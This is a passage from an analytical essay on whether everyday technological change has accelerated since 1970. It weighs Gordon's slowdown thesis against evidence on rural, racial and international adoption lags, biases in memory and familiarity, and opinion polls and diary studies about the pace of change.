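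Gordon's dates are less secure than his claim about breadth. Knowledge at Wharton reports that he regards 1910 to 1940 as the most intensive period of change, and that he finds the urban home of 1940 "surprisingly similar to the way we live today". But in 1940, 45% of American homes still lacked complete plumbing. The share with it rose by 10 percentage points in the 1940s, 19 in the 1950s and 10 in the 1960s. By that measure, the average home changed fastest after the city home had already become modern. (Productivity also grew faster after 1920 than before, which Gordon explains partly by the decades it took factories to make good use of electricity.)

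### What the slowdown leaves out

Gordon says that the move from mainframes to personal computers, the web and smartphones was the fastest transition of all, but he discounts it because it affected "a limited sphere of experience". He notes that all spending on electronic entertainment, communications and information technology was only about 7% of American GDP in 2014.

Spending is a poor guide to importance, though. The Census Bureau counted 92.2 million households that paid for water and sewerage in 2024, and only about 26.3 million of them paid more than $1,000 that year. Water is a small expense for most families, yet Gordon rightly treats running water as one of the greatest improvements in the history of the home. Low spending on the internet therefore doesn't make it unimportant. To show that the newer technologies matter less, Gordon needs evidence about how people live with and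 without them.

Human Progress, a website that argues living standards are improving, quotes the mathematician Eric Weinstein's version of the thought experiment. If you ignore fashions and take away the computer screens, Weinstein asks, "how do you know you're not in 1973?" The website replies that leaving out the screens is cheating, since much of the progress since then came through computers, including safer aircraft and cheaper goods from abroad. As a criticism of the test, this seems right to me. Any period looks stagnant without its most important new technology, and a city apartment of 1940 would look much more like one of 1890 if the visitor had to ignore everything electrical. But Weinstein's question still points to a difference between the periods, because a visitor to 1940 who ignored electricity would still find a car outside and a bathroom down the hall.

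In medicine, the slowdown is real but easy to exaggerate. American life expectancy rose about half as fast per year in the second half of the twentieth century as in the first, and Gordon says medical progress has slowed since the great advances of 1940 to 1970. However, someone who fell asleep in 1970 would not have heard of MRI scans, drugs that keep people with HIV alive for decades, or mRNA vaccines. Many of the later advances help older people with chronic diseases, so a healthy sleeper could walk through the house and the street without noticing them. The sleeper would also not notice that a child in 1930 had survived because of clean water, and a fair comparison would have to count both the earlier and the later health gains.

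Like Krugman's kitchen test, figures for the share of households that own something don't capture improvements in things people already had. The share of households with two or more cars rose from 22% in 1960 to 56% in 2000, partly because the later census counted small trucks and vans. The share with at least one car rose much less, from 79% to 90%. Human Progress points out that aircraft have not become faster in fifty years but have become much safer and more affordable. Gordon in effect calls such changes refinements. He accepts that cars are safer and more convenient and that televisions have large, sharp screens, but says they do the same jobs as before.

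But quality improved in the earlier period too. A car of 1940 was far better than a car of 1910, and ownership figures miss that improvement just as they miss the later ones. Accounting for quality therefore raises the measured pace of change in both periods. It would overturn Gordon's conclusion only if quality improved much faster after 1970, and the examples of cars and aircraft don't show that it did.

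Human Progress also argues that small improvements compound. It takes its rates from the energy researcher Vaclav Smil, who thinks progress in essential industries has been disappointingly slow. Batteries improve by 2% a year, energy production becomes 1.5% more efficient, and the energy needed to make steel falls by about 2%. Human Progress multiplies these together and concludes that a battery-powered steel device would improve by a little over 5% a year and double in 15 years. The multiplication is doubtful, since cheaper steel lowers the cost of producing a device without making it work better. Even a steady 5% a year would not show that progress was as fast after 1970 as before.

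### City and farm

Gordon's figures for 1940 describe city homes, and Krugman's time traveller also visited a city apartment. A visitor to a Southern farm would have reached a different conclusion. *The Rural Electrification of Northeast Mississippi* (Morris, 2011) reports that 84.8% of homes in cities and towns had electricity in 1930, but only 10.4% of rural homes did. In Mississippi, 1.5% of farm homes had electric light, the lowest share of any state. Laundry on a Mississippi farm took a whole day. A woman pumped water from a well, heated it in a kettle over a wood fire and scrubbed the clothes on a washboard, usually with homemade soap. A woman in a city could fill a washing machine with hot water from the tap.

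Electric power had existed for decades, but a power line cost around $2,000 a mile in the mid-1930s, and electricity companies did not expect to recover that cost from farms. In 1935 President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration, which lent money to cooperatives that built the lines. NCpedia reports that in North Carolina roughly 3% of farmers had electricity in 1935, about 24% of farms had it by 1940, and more than 95% had it by the mid-1950s. The *adoption lag*, the time between a technology's invention and its use by a given population, was therefore more than half a century for most of these families.

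The difference between farm and city is enough to reverse the result of a comparison like Murphy's. Suppose one sleeper on a North Carolina farm goes from 1870 to 1935 and another from 1935 to 2000, each missing 65 years. The first wakes to cars on the road and perhaps a neighbour's radio, but most likely still has to draw water from a well and light a kerosene lamp. The second wakes to electric light, a tap, an indoor toilet, a refrigerator, a washing machine, television, antibiotics and a computer. The second clearly has the greater shock at home, whereas in a New York apartment the first would have, even though the inventions and the dates are the same.

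Farms also acquired things in a different order from cities. Only 4.5% of American farms had a radio in 1925, but 72.8% had one by 1945, according to the Census of Agriculture's *Specified Farm Facilities for the United States*. In 1945, 47.6% had electricity in the house and 28.7% had running water, so many farm families must have listened to battery radios by lamplight. More than 800,000 farms were close to a power line but had no electricity in the house, so a nearby line didn't always change daily life.

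The share of farms with a telephone fell from 38.7% in 1920 to 25% in 1940, probably because many farmers could no longer afford one. A farmer who slept through those twenty years could have woken up to find the telephone gone. Car ownership varied widely among rural areas. Knowledge at Wharton notes that 93% of Iowa farmers owned cars by 1926, a higher rate than in cities. In Grayson County, Virginia, 70% of farm operators still had no car in 1945, according to New River Notes' *Housing of Grayson Farm Folk*.

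The gap between city and farm plumbing remained wide in 1950. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Housing—General Characteristics* reports that 86.8% of city homes and 27.7% of farm homes had a private flush toilet. Farm homes were more than twice as likely to have a mechanical refrigerator as a private flush toilet. A toilet needed pipes, a pump and a way to dispose of waste, while a refrigerator needed only an electrical socket.

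### Race and region

Homes in the South generally got complete plumbing later than homes in the Northeast. In 1940, 68% of Southern homes lacked it, compared with 25% in the Northeast, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Complete Plumbing and Kitchen Facilities*. By 1990 there was almost no difference. A Southern sleeper would therefore date the transformation of the home later than a Northern one.

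Within the South, Black families usually got new technologies last. Counts in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Sixteenth Census of the United States 1940* (1943) imply that about 72% of white households in the region had a radio, but only 30% of nonwhite households did. Among Mississippi farm families of all races, about 28% had one. National averages hide these differences because households that already had a technology outnumbered those still waiting for it.

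The gap between white and nonwhite households persisted in cities. *Housing of the Nonwhite Population* (Franklin, 1952), a study for the federal housing agency, reports that half of nonwhite urban families had both hot and cold running water indoors in 1950, compared with 87% of white ones. Nearly 42% of nonwhite urban homes had no private flush toilet, compared with 10% of white ones. Discrimination was part of the reason. Franklin describes neighbourhood restrictions that kept nonwhite families in crowded districts, and new suburbs that excluded them altogether.

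The nonwhite farm population fell by 1.4 million during the 1940s as people moved to cities in the South and elsewhere. A family that left a Mississippi farm for Chicago could encounter several decades of advances in domestic technology after a day's travel, much as Rip van Winkle would after his long sleep. How much changed for them depended on the home they could get. A family that moved into an apartment with a shared toilet and no hot water would have seen more modern technology in the streets than at home.

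### China and the rest of the world

Gordon applies the special century only to the United States, which he regards as having been at the technological frontier since the Civil War. He says Western Europe and Japan largely caught up in the second half of the twentieth century and China is well on its way to doing so. In China, refrigerators, washing machines, telephones and private cars reached ordinary homes mostly within the last forty years. Computers and smartphones arrived in the same period, before many families had acquired all the older machines.

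Someone who fell asleep in a Chinese village in the mid-1980s and woke up today would have missed the arrival of much of the technology of Gordon's special century, as well as the whole digital age. Few, if any, forty-year periods in American history changed as many parts of the home. From 1900 to 1940, most American households got electric light and cars came to the streets, but almost half of homes still lacked complete plumbing in 1940.

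China's experience is weak evidence that invention has sped up, because most of what those families acquired already existed elsewhere. It is better evidence of how inventions spread. A country that starts late can adopt a century's worth of inventions together, so its people may live through faster change than the first users did. Like the American burst, this one will end once nearly every household has a refrigerator and a tap, because the share of households that have them cannot rise above 100 percent.

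Other countries are still adopting these technologies. Human Progress reports that almost all of India has access to electricity and that about 60% of Indonesian households now have a refrigerator, a share the United States passed in the 1940s. An Indonesian family may buy its first smartphone before its first refrigerator.

The pace of change in everyday technology therefore depends on whether it is measured by new inventions or by the number of people whose lives they change. Gordon's case for a slowdown is strong for urban American households, which had most of the technology of a modern home by 1940. But China and India together have about a third of the world's population. If each person's experience counts equally, the fastest change in everyday life may well have come after 1970, in homes that got electric light, refrigerators and smartphones within one generation.

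## How memory and familiarity distort the comparison

People who try the thought experiment rarely look up census tables, which record when American homes got bathtubs and radios. They rely on what they remember and what seems new to them, and psychologists have found errors in both. Most of the psychologists' experiments measure related things, such as attitudes to inventions or memories of dates, rather than the pace of technological change itself.

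People can badly misjudge how much things changed and still be right about whether change sped up. Someone who believes that everything changed twice as much as it did will exaggerate what both of Murphy's sleepers missed, but will still judge correctly which one missed more. A bias creates a false speed-up or slowdown only if it affects one period more than the other.

### Inventions from before one's birth

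People tend to prefer technologies that are older than they are. *The Golden Age Is Behind Us* (Smiley and Fisher, 2022) reports four studies with 2,454 adults from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The first study used aerogel, a real technology that few people have heard of. Some participants read that it was invented 15 years before they were born, and others that it was invented 15 years after, as Fisher explains in Nautilus' *Why Are People Biased Against New Technology?* (2022). Those who got the earlier date rated aerogel more favourably, although its properties were the same.

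In the other three studies, participants rated real technologies, and their age when each was invented strongly predicted their attitude to it. Fisher says that the follow-up work covered more than 60 technologies and that scepticism increased gradually the later in a person's life an invention arrived. The aerogel study is cleaner evidence because its date gave participants no good reason to like aerogel less, whereas older people may have good reasons to dislike smartphones.

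These ratings measure whether people think a technology is good, which could bias a comparison in either direction. People who measure change by how much life has improved will give recent inventions too little credit and tend to see a slowdown, while those who measure it by how strange the world has become may make the opposite mistake. Fisher says people treat inventions from before their birth as part of how the world works, and it is easy to forget that a tap over the sink was ever new. This makes earlier change look smaller than it was and recent change look fast by comparison.

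The first of these errors could explain why believers in a slowdown, such as Murphy and Sumner, give most of the credit to inventions older than they are. But they would also do this if they were right. Asking people of different ages when technology changed fastest could test the explanation. If the bias is at work, people born later should choose later periods, and someone born in 2010 should see the smartphone as part of a past era of faster change. If people of 25 and 75 both choose the early twentieth century, their ages can't explain the choice.

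People also tend to blame unfamiliar technology. In December 2019, psychologists gave 1,500 American adults a list of technologies and social changes. Respondents marked which ones they had grown up with and, separately, which ones they blamed for a decline in today's youth. They were 56% more likely to blame something they had not grown up with. For example, about 74% of respondents blamed social media, compared with 66% of those who had grown up with it.

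The psychologists compared each person's answers about different items, so general grumpiness among older respondents does not explain the result. However, they told respondents that children seemed to be in decline, which invited them to look for something to blame. Respondents also blamed newer technologies more than older ones. If people give the most weight to whatever worries them, they may overestimate recent change, but the psychologists did not ask how much anything had changed.

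### Guessing how much has changed

In Experimental History's *You're probably wrong about how things have changed*, the psychologist Adam Mastroianni describes how he and fellow psychologist Jason Dana tested whether people know how much public attitudes have changed. They started with 51 questions that pollsters had asked Americans at least twice, ten or more years apart. Each of 943 participants saw 20 of the questions and estimated how the public had answered on the earliest and latest dates.

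The average guess was wrong about the amount of change on 49 of the 51 questions. Participants overestimated the change on 57% of the questions, underestimated it on 20%, and got the direction wrong on another 20%. For instance, they knew that more Americans would vote for a woman for president now than in 1978, but they greatly overestimated the increase. In a second study, Mastroianni and Dana found that people exaggerated the shift towards liberal views, especially on the issues they most associated with being liberal or conservative. They seemed to be relying on a stereotype of a very conservative past.

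A similar stereotype of a primitive past would make technological change look larger, and could also make it falsely appear to accelerate. In 1940, 44% of American households already had a mechanical refrigerator. Someone who imagines that almost nobody did will attribute the whole rise in ownership to the years after 1940. This mistake makes the later sleeper seem to miss more change than they would, and the earlier sleeper less.

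Vartanova, Eriksson and Strimling (2025), in *The accuracy of gist*, think the verdict on the public was too harsh. They combined Mastroianni and Dana's data with two other data sets, for a total of 2,236 people, and tested whether participants could tell large changes from small ones. In each data set, the average perceived change correlated with the actual change at 0.71 or 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match. Among participants who thought an attitude had changed, 70% on average got the direction right, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

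Both analyses can be correct, since people who overestimate nearly every change may still know which changes were biggest. A Rip van Winkle comparison only requires ranking changes by size, so the reanalysis gives mild support to anyone who trusts their impression of a wide gap. But the participants ranked changes in different attitudes, such as approval of gay marriage and support for gun laws, over broadly similar decades. A test of acceleration would instead require them to rank an earlier period against a later one.

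Vartanova and colleagues also found that people underestimated the fastest changes, including the growth in support for gay marriage. If the same is true of technology, a burst of change and a quiet period would look more alike than they were, which would hide a real slowdown as well as a real acceleration.

### Inventions in the wrong decade

People can also misjudge the pace by putting an invention in the wrong period. Sherman and Yousif's *An illusion of time caused by repeated experience* found that repetition makes the first encounter with something seem longer ago. In the first experiment, 50 people watched a stream of 250 pictures of objects, in which some pictures appeared once and others up to five times. Participants then marked on a timeline when they had first seen each picture. They placed the repeated pictures as much as 22% farther back than unrepeated ones that had appeared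 just before them.

In another of the six experiments, participants saw two pictures side by side and had to say which had come first. They chose the repeated picture 78% of the time, even though it had always come second. This error is surprising because people remembered the repeated pictures better, and older theories of memory imply that a strong memory should feel recent. The largest distortion across the experiments was about 25%.

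Most people have used their phones far more often than anyone saw those pictures. If the effect carried over in full to a span of twenty years, it would shift dates by a quarter of that span, or five years, and a phone first used ten years ago might seem to have arrived fifteen years ago. Errors like this would move inventions out of the recent past and make recent change look slower than it was.

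It is far from certain that results about pictures apply to phones. The longest experiment ran from Monday to Friday, with a memory test the following week, and 47 of the 60 participants showed the effect, placing repeated pictures too early. By then, their timelines had almost no relation to the true order of the pictures. They may have reasoned that a picture they had seen several times must have started early. Sherman and Yousif doubt that this fully explains the effect, because in a follow-up the people who reported using that strategy more did not show a larger effect. In a small pilot study, they asked when each picture had *last* appeared, and 14 of 15 people placed repeated pictures too late. People could therefore give conflicting answers when asked when the smartphone arrived and how recent it feels.

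People may also make the opposite error about inventions that predate them. npower (2013), a British energy company, announced that Britons thought many household appliances were almost four decades younger than they are. Many respondents dated them to the previous 50 or 60 years, when some were over a century old. The company gave the example of the dishwasher, which it dates to the 1890s. Such mistakes make it seem that more was invented in the recent past and less in the distant past, so technological change appears to accelerate.

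npower's publicity survey is weak evidence, and the respondents may have been thinking of when appliances became common rather than when they were invented. Someone who dates the dishwasher to the 1950s is about sixty years too late for the first machine, but David Henderson's family home still had no dishwasher in 1967. The survey also doesn't contradict the picture experiments, because those tested memories of a first encounter and none of npower's respondents could remember the first dishwasher.

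When recalling events from their own lives, people tend to date distant events too recently and recent events too far back, according to *The Passage of Years*, a 2021 paper on why years seem to fly by. Psychologists call this telescoping. If people misdated inventions in the same way, too many inventions would seem to date from the middle of their lives. Whether that suggested a speed-up or a slowdown would depend on which year separated the two periods being compared.

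The sense that time speeds up is a separate matter. In a 2005 study of about 500 Austrians and Germans, older people were more likely to say the previous ten years had passed quickly. *Memory encoding for new information, not autobiographical memory load* lists later studies with similar results from several countries, including Japan and New Zealand. If a decade feels short, its changes may seem sudden, but it can also feel short because little happened in it. Scholars often blame technological change for the feeling that life moves quickly, yet *The time of your life* (2026) notes that this idea has received "scant direct testing".

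### Curves remembered as straight lines

Acceleration is hard to perceive even in a series of numbers. In March 2020, researchers asked participants to guess the total number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. The real curve was getting steeper, but *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* reports that the average guesses lay almost on a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. Participants underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

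Remembering growth as a straight line can hide its acceleration. If a device's users double every ten years, from 100 to 200, 400, 800 and 1,600, it gains 300 users in the first twenty years and 1,200 in the next twenty. Someone who remembers the first and last figures correctly but assumes steady growth between them will put the halfway figure at 850 instead of 400, and will think the device gained 750 users in each half.

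Of all the biases here, this one comes closest to a mistake about pace in retrospect, and it works against believers in acceleration such as Kurzweil and Urban. New technologies can spread exponentially, at least for a while, and *Intuition and exponential growth* lists their adoption among the processes that exponential functions can describe. But the coronavirus study covered only five days and a single number that was rising very fast. And a person who remembers a rising curve as a straight line will think the pace was steady, so the bias could explain why someone fails to notice an acceleration, but not why Krugman and Murphy see a marked slowdown.

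People make a related mistake about the future. Ostinelli and Luna (2024), in *Acceleration Neglect in Trend Extrapolations*, found that when people extend a trend, they give less weight to unexpected events that could speed it up than to those that could slow it down. They attribute this to a naive understanding of physics. Someone who imagines a sleeper waking in 2060 might therefore allow for a war or a recession that delays new technology, but allow too little for a discovery that brings it forward, and so expect the future to be less strange than they should. The finding doesn't directly address whether 1950 to 2015 brought more change than 1885 to 1950.

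Harvey and Reimers, who study how people make forecasts, point out that flattening a trend may be a reasonable response to uncertainty. A forecaster who can't tell how steep a trend is will make the smallest errors, on average, by assuming it is as steep as the typical trend. Likewise, someone who has no idea whether change was faster before or after 1970 might sensibly start by assuming the pace was about the same.

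Researchers have also asked people whether they feel an acceleration. In *Perceived Acceleration in Working Life and Meaning in Life* (2026), participants compared their situation with that of two years earlier. One item asked whether they now had to update their knowledge for work more or less often. The answers show whether participants felt an acceleration at work, but checking whether that feeling was accurate would require knowing how often their knowledge actually went out of date in both years.

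### Do people overrate recent change or underrate it?

Santos, who thinks people should judge change by proportions, also has a psychological explanation for why they overrate recent technology. He appeals to the availability bias described by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which leads people to overestimate the probability of memorable events because examples come to mind easily. Santos argues in UXPA Magazine that something similar happens across generations. People remember the changes of their own lifetime but have to learn about earlier ones. They treat their grandparents as a fixed starting point and forget that their grandparents lived through a transformation too.

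Santos's historical examples show how much people can forget. Claude Chappe's optical telegraph, which dates from 1791, spelled out messages in code with a pair of movable wooden arms. It cut the time to send a message from Paris to Toulon from three days on horseback to minutes, yet few people today would think to include it in a list of great inventions. If he is right, most Rip van Winkle comparisons lean towards acceleration because people forget older changes, and lists of inventions favour recent entries for much the same reason. Writers who describe a grandparent's life in detail, as Sumner and Phil do, are partly protected against this error.

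In *Why We Likely Underappreciate the Pace of Technological Progress*, Alexey Guzey draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that people adapt to improvements and stop noticing them. Gmail's autocomplete writes half of his emails, but he is mostly disappointed that he still has to write the other half. Antibiotics probably saved his life when he was 11 and again when he was 13, and he almost never thinks about it. Guzey suggests that people always have roughly the same number of worries, so they look back over ten years, feel no better and decide that something is wrong with progress. He bases the general argument on introspection and is about 70% sure that it makes sense.

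Guzey says that people would feel let down by technology whatever the actual pace of progress. If so, the fact that many people feel this way is not evidence of a slowdown. But his argument is about whether life feels better, and someone can be no happier with a smartphone and still know that it changed how they spend their day.

The two accounts are also more compatible than they look. People who have adapted to their phones have adapted at least as thoroughly to electric light, which most of them have never lived without. If adaptation deepens with time, people would underrate all technological progress, as Guzey thinks, but they would underrate the oldest changes most, so recent change would still look too large by comparison, as Santos thinks. For Guzey's argument to suggest a false slowdown, people must discount recent improvements more than old ones.

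*Efficiency Neglect*, by Dana, Newman and Voichek, provides better evidence that people underrate progress. A representative sample of 1,000 Americans estimated how long an average worker had to work to buy everyday goods in 2019, compared with 2009. A second sample of 499 compared 2023 with 1980, using a list that included expensive items such as refrigerators and lawnmowers. Nearly all the goods took less work to buy in the later year. A refrigerator that took about 80 hours of work to buy in 1980 now takes about 20. Yet participants believed, on average, that every product took more work to buy than before, even though they could earn a small bonus for accurate estimates.

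Adaptation does not seem to be the cause. Dana and colleagues argue that people think about how a growing population uses up goods and forget that production becomes more efficient. In a later study, the error shrank when participants first considered their own beliefs about technological progress, while thinking about rising demand made no difference. The participants knew about the progress but had not thought of it. This is closer to Santos's explanation than to Guzey's, although the oversight led participants to underrate change. Because the goods had stayed much the same, as rice and electricity have, the experiment does not show whether people underrate the effect of something entirely new.

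Mastroianni and Dana's work provides some evidence against Santos. They expected older people to make smaller errors about the past, having lived through more of it, but found that old and young people were equally biased no matter how far back the questions went. If living through a change made it seem larger, the two groups should have differed. But attitudes are harder to observe than cars and telephones, so age might matter more for technology.

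Researchers could test availability directly by asking people of different ages what share of American homes had complete plumbing in 1940, 1970 and 2000. The true answers, from the household figures, are 55%, 93% and 99%. Someone who guessed 20%, 60% and 99% would be mistaking a sharp slowdown for a steady rise. Asking about enough technologies, including computers and other late arrivals, would show whether people overestimate the gains of their own lifetime and underestimate earlier ones, as Santos predicts.

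That test would not settle whether adaptation matters, because a person can know exactly how many homes have a computer and still feel that computers made little difference. Researchers would need to ask people how much a device had changed their lives, once soon after they got it and again ten years later. Guzey's account implies that the rating should fall as they get used to the device, while Santos's implies that it should hold fairly steady, since people can easily recall something they bought as adults and still use every day. A fall would not be conclusive, because the first rating might have been too enthusiastic, but a stable rating would be strong evidence against adaptation.

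| Bias | Likely effect on a judgement of pace | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Availability: people recall the changes of their own lifetime more easily | Towards acceleration | Weak; historical examples, and old and young made equal errors about attitudes |
| Familiarity: inventions from before one's birth seem good and natural | Towards a slowdown if people judge improvement, towards acceleration if they judge strangeness | Good for attitudes to technology, indirect for pace |
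| Adaptation: people stop noticing improvements | Lowers estimates of progress, with an unclear effect on comparisons between periods | Weak; introspection, though experiments on prices also find underrated progress |
| Stereotype of a backward past | Towards acceleration | Good for public attitudes, indirect for technology |
| Repetition: familiar things seem to have started longer ago | Towards a slowdown | Good for pictures over minutes or days, indirect for inventions over decades |
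| Dating old inventions too late | Towards acceleration | Weak; a company's survey |
| Neglect of acceleration | Towards a steady pace | Good for forecasts and short series of numbers, indirect for technology |

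## Asking people: polls, diaries, choices and real absences

The thought experiment requires guessing how an imaginary person would react, but researchers can instead ask real people about their own lives. Pollsters have asked about inventions and the pace of change since the 1940s, one economist persuaded blog readers to rate their waking hours, and other researchers have offered people money to give up Facebook. A few people have experienced long absences similar to Rip van Winkle's, in prison or in the wilderness.

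It is easy to confuse whether change is too fast with whether it is faster than before, or with which period changed most. Whether it is too fast depends on what people want as well as on the pace. A nurse who has to learn new software every year may find change too fast and still believe an earlier generation saw more of it. A patient waiting for a cure may think medicine is speeding up but is still too slow. Most polls on the subject ask whether change is too fast, so they give little direct evidence about acceleration.

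### Is change too fast?

The longest series of answers comes from surveys in which Americans say whether they agree that "science makes our way of life change too fast". The National Science Board's *Public assessment of whether science makes life change too fast* (2018) gives results going back to 1979, and the National Science Foundation's *Science and Technology* continues them to 2022.

| Year | Percentage who agree | Survey |
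|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 53 | National Science Foundation |
| 1990 | 37 | National Science Foundation |
| 2001 | 39 | National Science Foundation |
| 2004 | 33 | University of Michigan |
| 2006 | 44 | General Social Survey |
| 2010 | 51 | General Social Survey |
| 2012 | 42 | General Social Survey |
| 2014 | 52 | General Social Survey |
| 2016 | 51 | General Social Survey |
| 2018 | 49 | General Social Survey |
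| 2022 | 47 | General Social Survey |

The apparent growth in unease depends on the starting year. The foundation compares an average of 41% for 1995 to 2012 with 50% for 2014 to 2022, but 53% agreed in 1979. Agreement also jumped 11 points between 2004 and 2006, and some of that jump may be due to the switch from the Michigan survey to the General Social Survey, a long-running study by the research organisation NORC.

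Agreement then fell by nine points between 2010 and 2012 and rose by ten over the next two years, although the survey stayed the same. Those swings are too large to be sampling error alone. But it is hard to believe that science slowed down and sped up again within four years in a way that ordinary people noticed. Something other than the pace of change must have changed many of these answers.

People who live through the same years also answer differently. Demo Memo's *Science Makes Our Way of Life Change Too Fast* (2017) breaks down the General Social Survey by generation. (It puts overall agreement at 45% in 2006 and 52% in 2016, a point above the foundation's figures, probably because it leaves out people who did not know.) In 2016, 68% of people aged 71 or older agreed, compared with 48% of Millennials. Agreement had risen by 15 points in ten years in the older group and by eight among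 Millennials, but members of both groups had also aged ten years, so ageing as well as technology could explain the rise.

Scientific knowledge makes an even bigger difference. In 2018, about 61% of people who did badly on questions about basic scientific facts agreed that life was changing too fast, compared with 36% of those who did well (National Science Board 2020). Both groups lived in the same country in the same year. If a pollster had found the same 25-point gap between two decades, many readers would have taken it as evidence that change had sped up.

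The form of the question also affects the answers. In 2014, when 52% of Americans agreed with the statement about science, YouGov found that Americans saw the pace of scientific and technical change as about right, with as many calling it too slow as too fast. The questions differed somewhat in wording but covered the same subject. People tend to agree when a pollster reads out a single statement, while YouGov's respondents could choose a middle answer.

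*Comparisons across half a century.* In 1968, 55% of Americans thought that the pace of scientific research was changing the world too fast. When HuffPost (2018) and YouGov put the question to 1,000 adults in December 2018, 41% did. HuffPost warns that polling methods have changed a great deal since 1968, and its own poll used an online panel. Polls from the same year can also differ by eight points, since the General Social Survey found 49% agreement with a similar statement in 2018. Someone who believes in a slowdown could still cite the decline, because 1968 fell near the end of Gordon's special century, and people about to watch the first Moon landing were seeing more change.

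A more recent fall is doubtful for another reason. NORC's *Americans' Evolving Views on Science* (2025) reports that agreement dropped from 41% in 1998 to 29% in September 2025, and interprets this as growing comfort with the pace of science. But 1998 looks like a mistake for 1988. According to *scichng*, a codebook entry for the General Social Survey, interviewers asked this version of the question only in 1988, when 595 of the 1,449 people who gave an opinion (41%) agreed. This version began "One trouble with science is", but the foundation's plainer statement got 40% agreement the same year, so the extra words seem to have made little difference.

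NORC's comparison also omits the 47% who agreed with the plainer statement in 2022. If the two series were comparable, agreement would have fallen by 18 points in three years, just as AI chatbots were spreading. A difference in how NORC ran the surveys more likely explains at least much of the fall. In 2025, 94% of respondents answered on the web, without an interviewer, whose presence can make people more likely to agree.

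More people agree when the question is broader. In October 2026, 83% of Americans told Ipsos that the world today is changing too fast, the highest share since the company first asked in 2024 (*Latest U.S. opinion polls*, 2026). Ipsos' separate annual Global Trends study put the figure at 75%. The question also covers wars, prices and politics, not only technology, and Ipsos' *Global Affairs* (2026) treats the 83% as further evidence of how stressed Americans are.

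On AI, the polls agree more closely. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), from February, puts the share of Americans who say it is moving too quickly at 63%, and a May poll cited by YouGov (2026) puts it at 71%. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports 64% for September, with only 8% saying too slowly. Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to say too quickly, by 76% to 54%. Members of the two parties use much the same AI, so the difference probably reflects how much they trust the companies and officials in charge of it, or what they think is at stake.

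Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measures something closer to the sleeper's surprise. In March 2026 its pollsters asked 1,397 adults whether AI was developing faster than they had expected. Of these, 51% said it was, 38% said it was developing about as fast as they had expected, and 8% said it was slower. The question leaves out what people want. But AI can develop faster than people expected either because it has sped up or because they expected little of it, and someone who correctly foresaw rapid acceleration would answer "about as fast".

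### Great inventions and favourite decades

None of these pollsters asked whether technology is changing faster than it used to, and in published polls, no one seems to have asked the public directly which period changed most. The closest questions were about inventions, improvements and decades.

In 1947 the Gallup Organization asked Americans to name the greatest invention of all time. Electricity came first with 29%, the atom bomb second with 17%, and radio third. The United States had dropped two atomic bombs on Japan less than two years earlier. When Gallup repeated the question in 2005, electricity was still first, but the bomb was no longer on the list, and the car and the computer now were. Electricity and the light bulb again came top in YouGov's 2014 version. Younger adults were about as likely to name the internet as electricity, while older ones were more likely to name the wheel.

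People can misjudge the importance of inventions from their own time. In 1947 a sixth of the public ranked the atomic bomb, then two years old, above the wheel and the telephone, but two generations later hardly anyone did. Some of the present enthusiasm for the internet might fade in the same way, though radio may be a better precedent, since YouGov notes that television never quite matched the importance people gave to radio in 1947.

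Electricity's long run at the top gives some support to Gordon, who thinks that the inventions of the late nineteenth century mattered more than anything since, because people who had lived with computers for decades still chose it. However, computers need electricity, so a careful respondent could name electricity first even if computers had changed daily life more. "Greatest" also invites people to think about all of history, and many evidently do, since the wheel is a popular answer. Its popularity is not evidence that change was fastest in the Bronze Age.

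YouGov also asked which invention people wished had never existed. Nuclear weapons led with 22%, while 10% named telephones, mainly mobile phones, the same share as guns. The computer and the internet were each named by 3%. A device can evidently change people's lives a great deal even if they wish it hadn't, so a poll about "great" inventions or "improvements" will miss some of that change.

That limits the use of a 2017 Pew survey, which asked an open-ended question about the biggest improvement to American life over the past fifty years or so. According to the World Economic Forum (2017), 42% of respondents named technology, far more than named anything else. The result fits poorly with the idea that nothing much has happened since 1967, but Murphy and Krugman could accept it, because technology may be the biggest improvement even in a half-century of slow progress.

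Pew Research Center's *Technology Triumphs, Morality Falters* reports a survey from the spring of 1999 in which 1,546 adults compared life then with life in the 1950s. While 63% said their own lives were better than their families' had been in the 1950s, only 44% said that life in the United States had improved. Those who said their own lives were better most often credited the economy, modern conveniences and technology, while those who thought the country had got worse blamed crime, drugs and family breakdown. The same person could therefore report great progress in their own life and decline in the country, so a single question about how much "life" has changed would mix the two.

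Pew also asked people to describe each decade of the century. They associated the 1920s with flappers, the 1950s with rock and roll, and the 1970s with disco and drugs. They called only the 1990s, which they were still living in, "high-tech" and "fast-paced". By Gordon's account, those words fit the 1920s far better, since millions of households got electric light and a car in that decade, but few respondents could remember it.

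In the summer of 2025, Pew asked 9,916 adults a question close to the time traveller's choice: "If you could choose, would you live..." in the past, the present or the future. The past and future options were each split at fifty years from the present (Pew Research Center, 2025). *Far more Americans say they'd like to live in the past* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports that 40% chose the present, 14% the future, 25% the past less than fifty years ago, and 20% the past fifty or more years ago.

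The fifth of Americans who chose a time before 1975 would not necessarily give up everything invented since. Pew did not ask them to picture a house without the internet or a hospital without MRI scanners, and people were plainly thinking about more than technology. White adults were more than twice as likely as Black adults to choose the distant past, by 24% to 11%, and Republicans were nearly twice as likely as Democrats. Black Americans have obvious reasons to avoid the 1950s that are unrelated to technology. A preference for 1960 could also reflect a liking for either rapid or slow change.

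### Caplan's diary

A diary can avoid some of these problems, because people report on the past hour instead of a half-century. The economist Bryan Caplan tried this in 2012, during the argument over Cowen's claim that innovation had stagnated. He asked readers of his blog to stop repeatedly during the day and record whether the last hour had been "noticeably better" because of an innovation introduced since 1990, and whether it had been noticeably better because of one introduced between 1950 and 1989. They scored each yes as 1 and each no as 0, and sent in their averages.

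Caplan predicted that the median score for innovations since 1990 would be at least 0.15, and that the median for 1950 to 1989 would be no more than three times as high. That October, he reported on Econlib that only 41 people had responded. The median was 1 for both periods, meaning that the typical respondent said innovations from each period had improved every waking hour.

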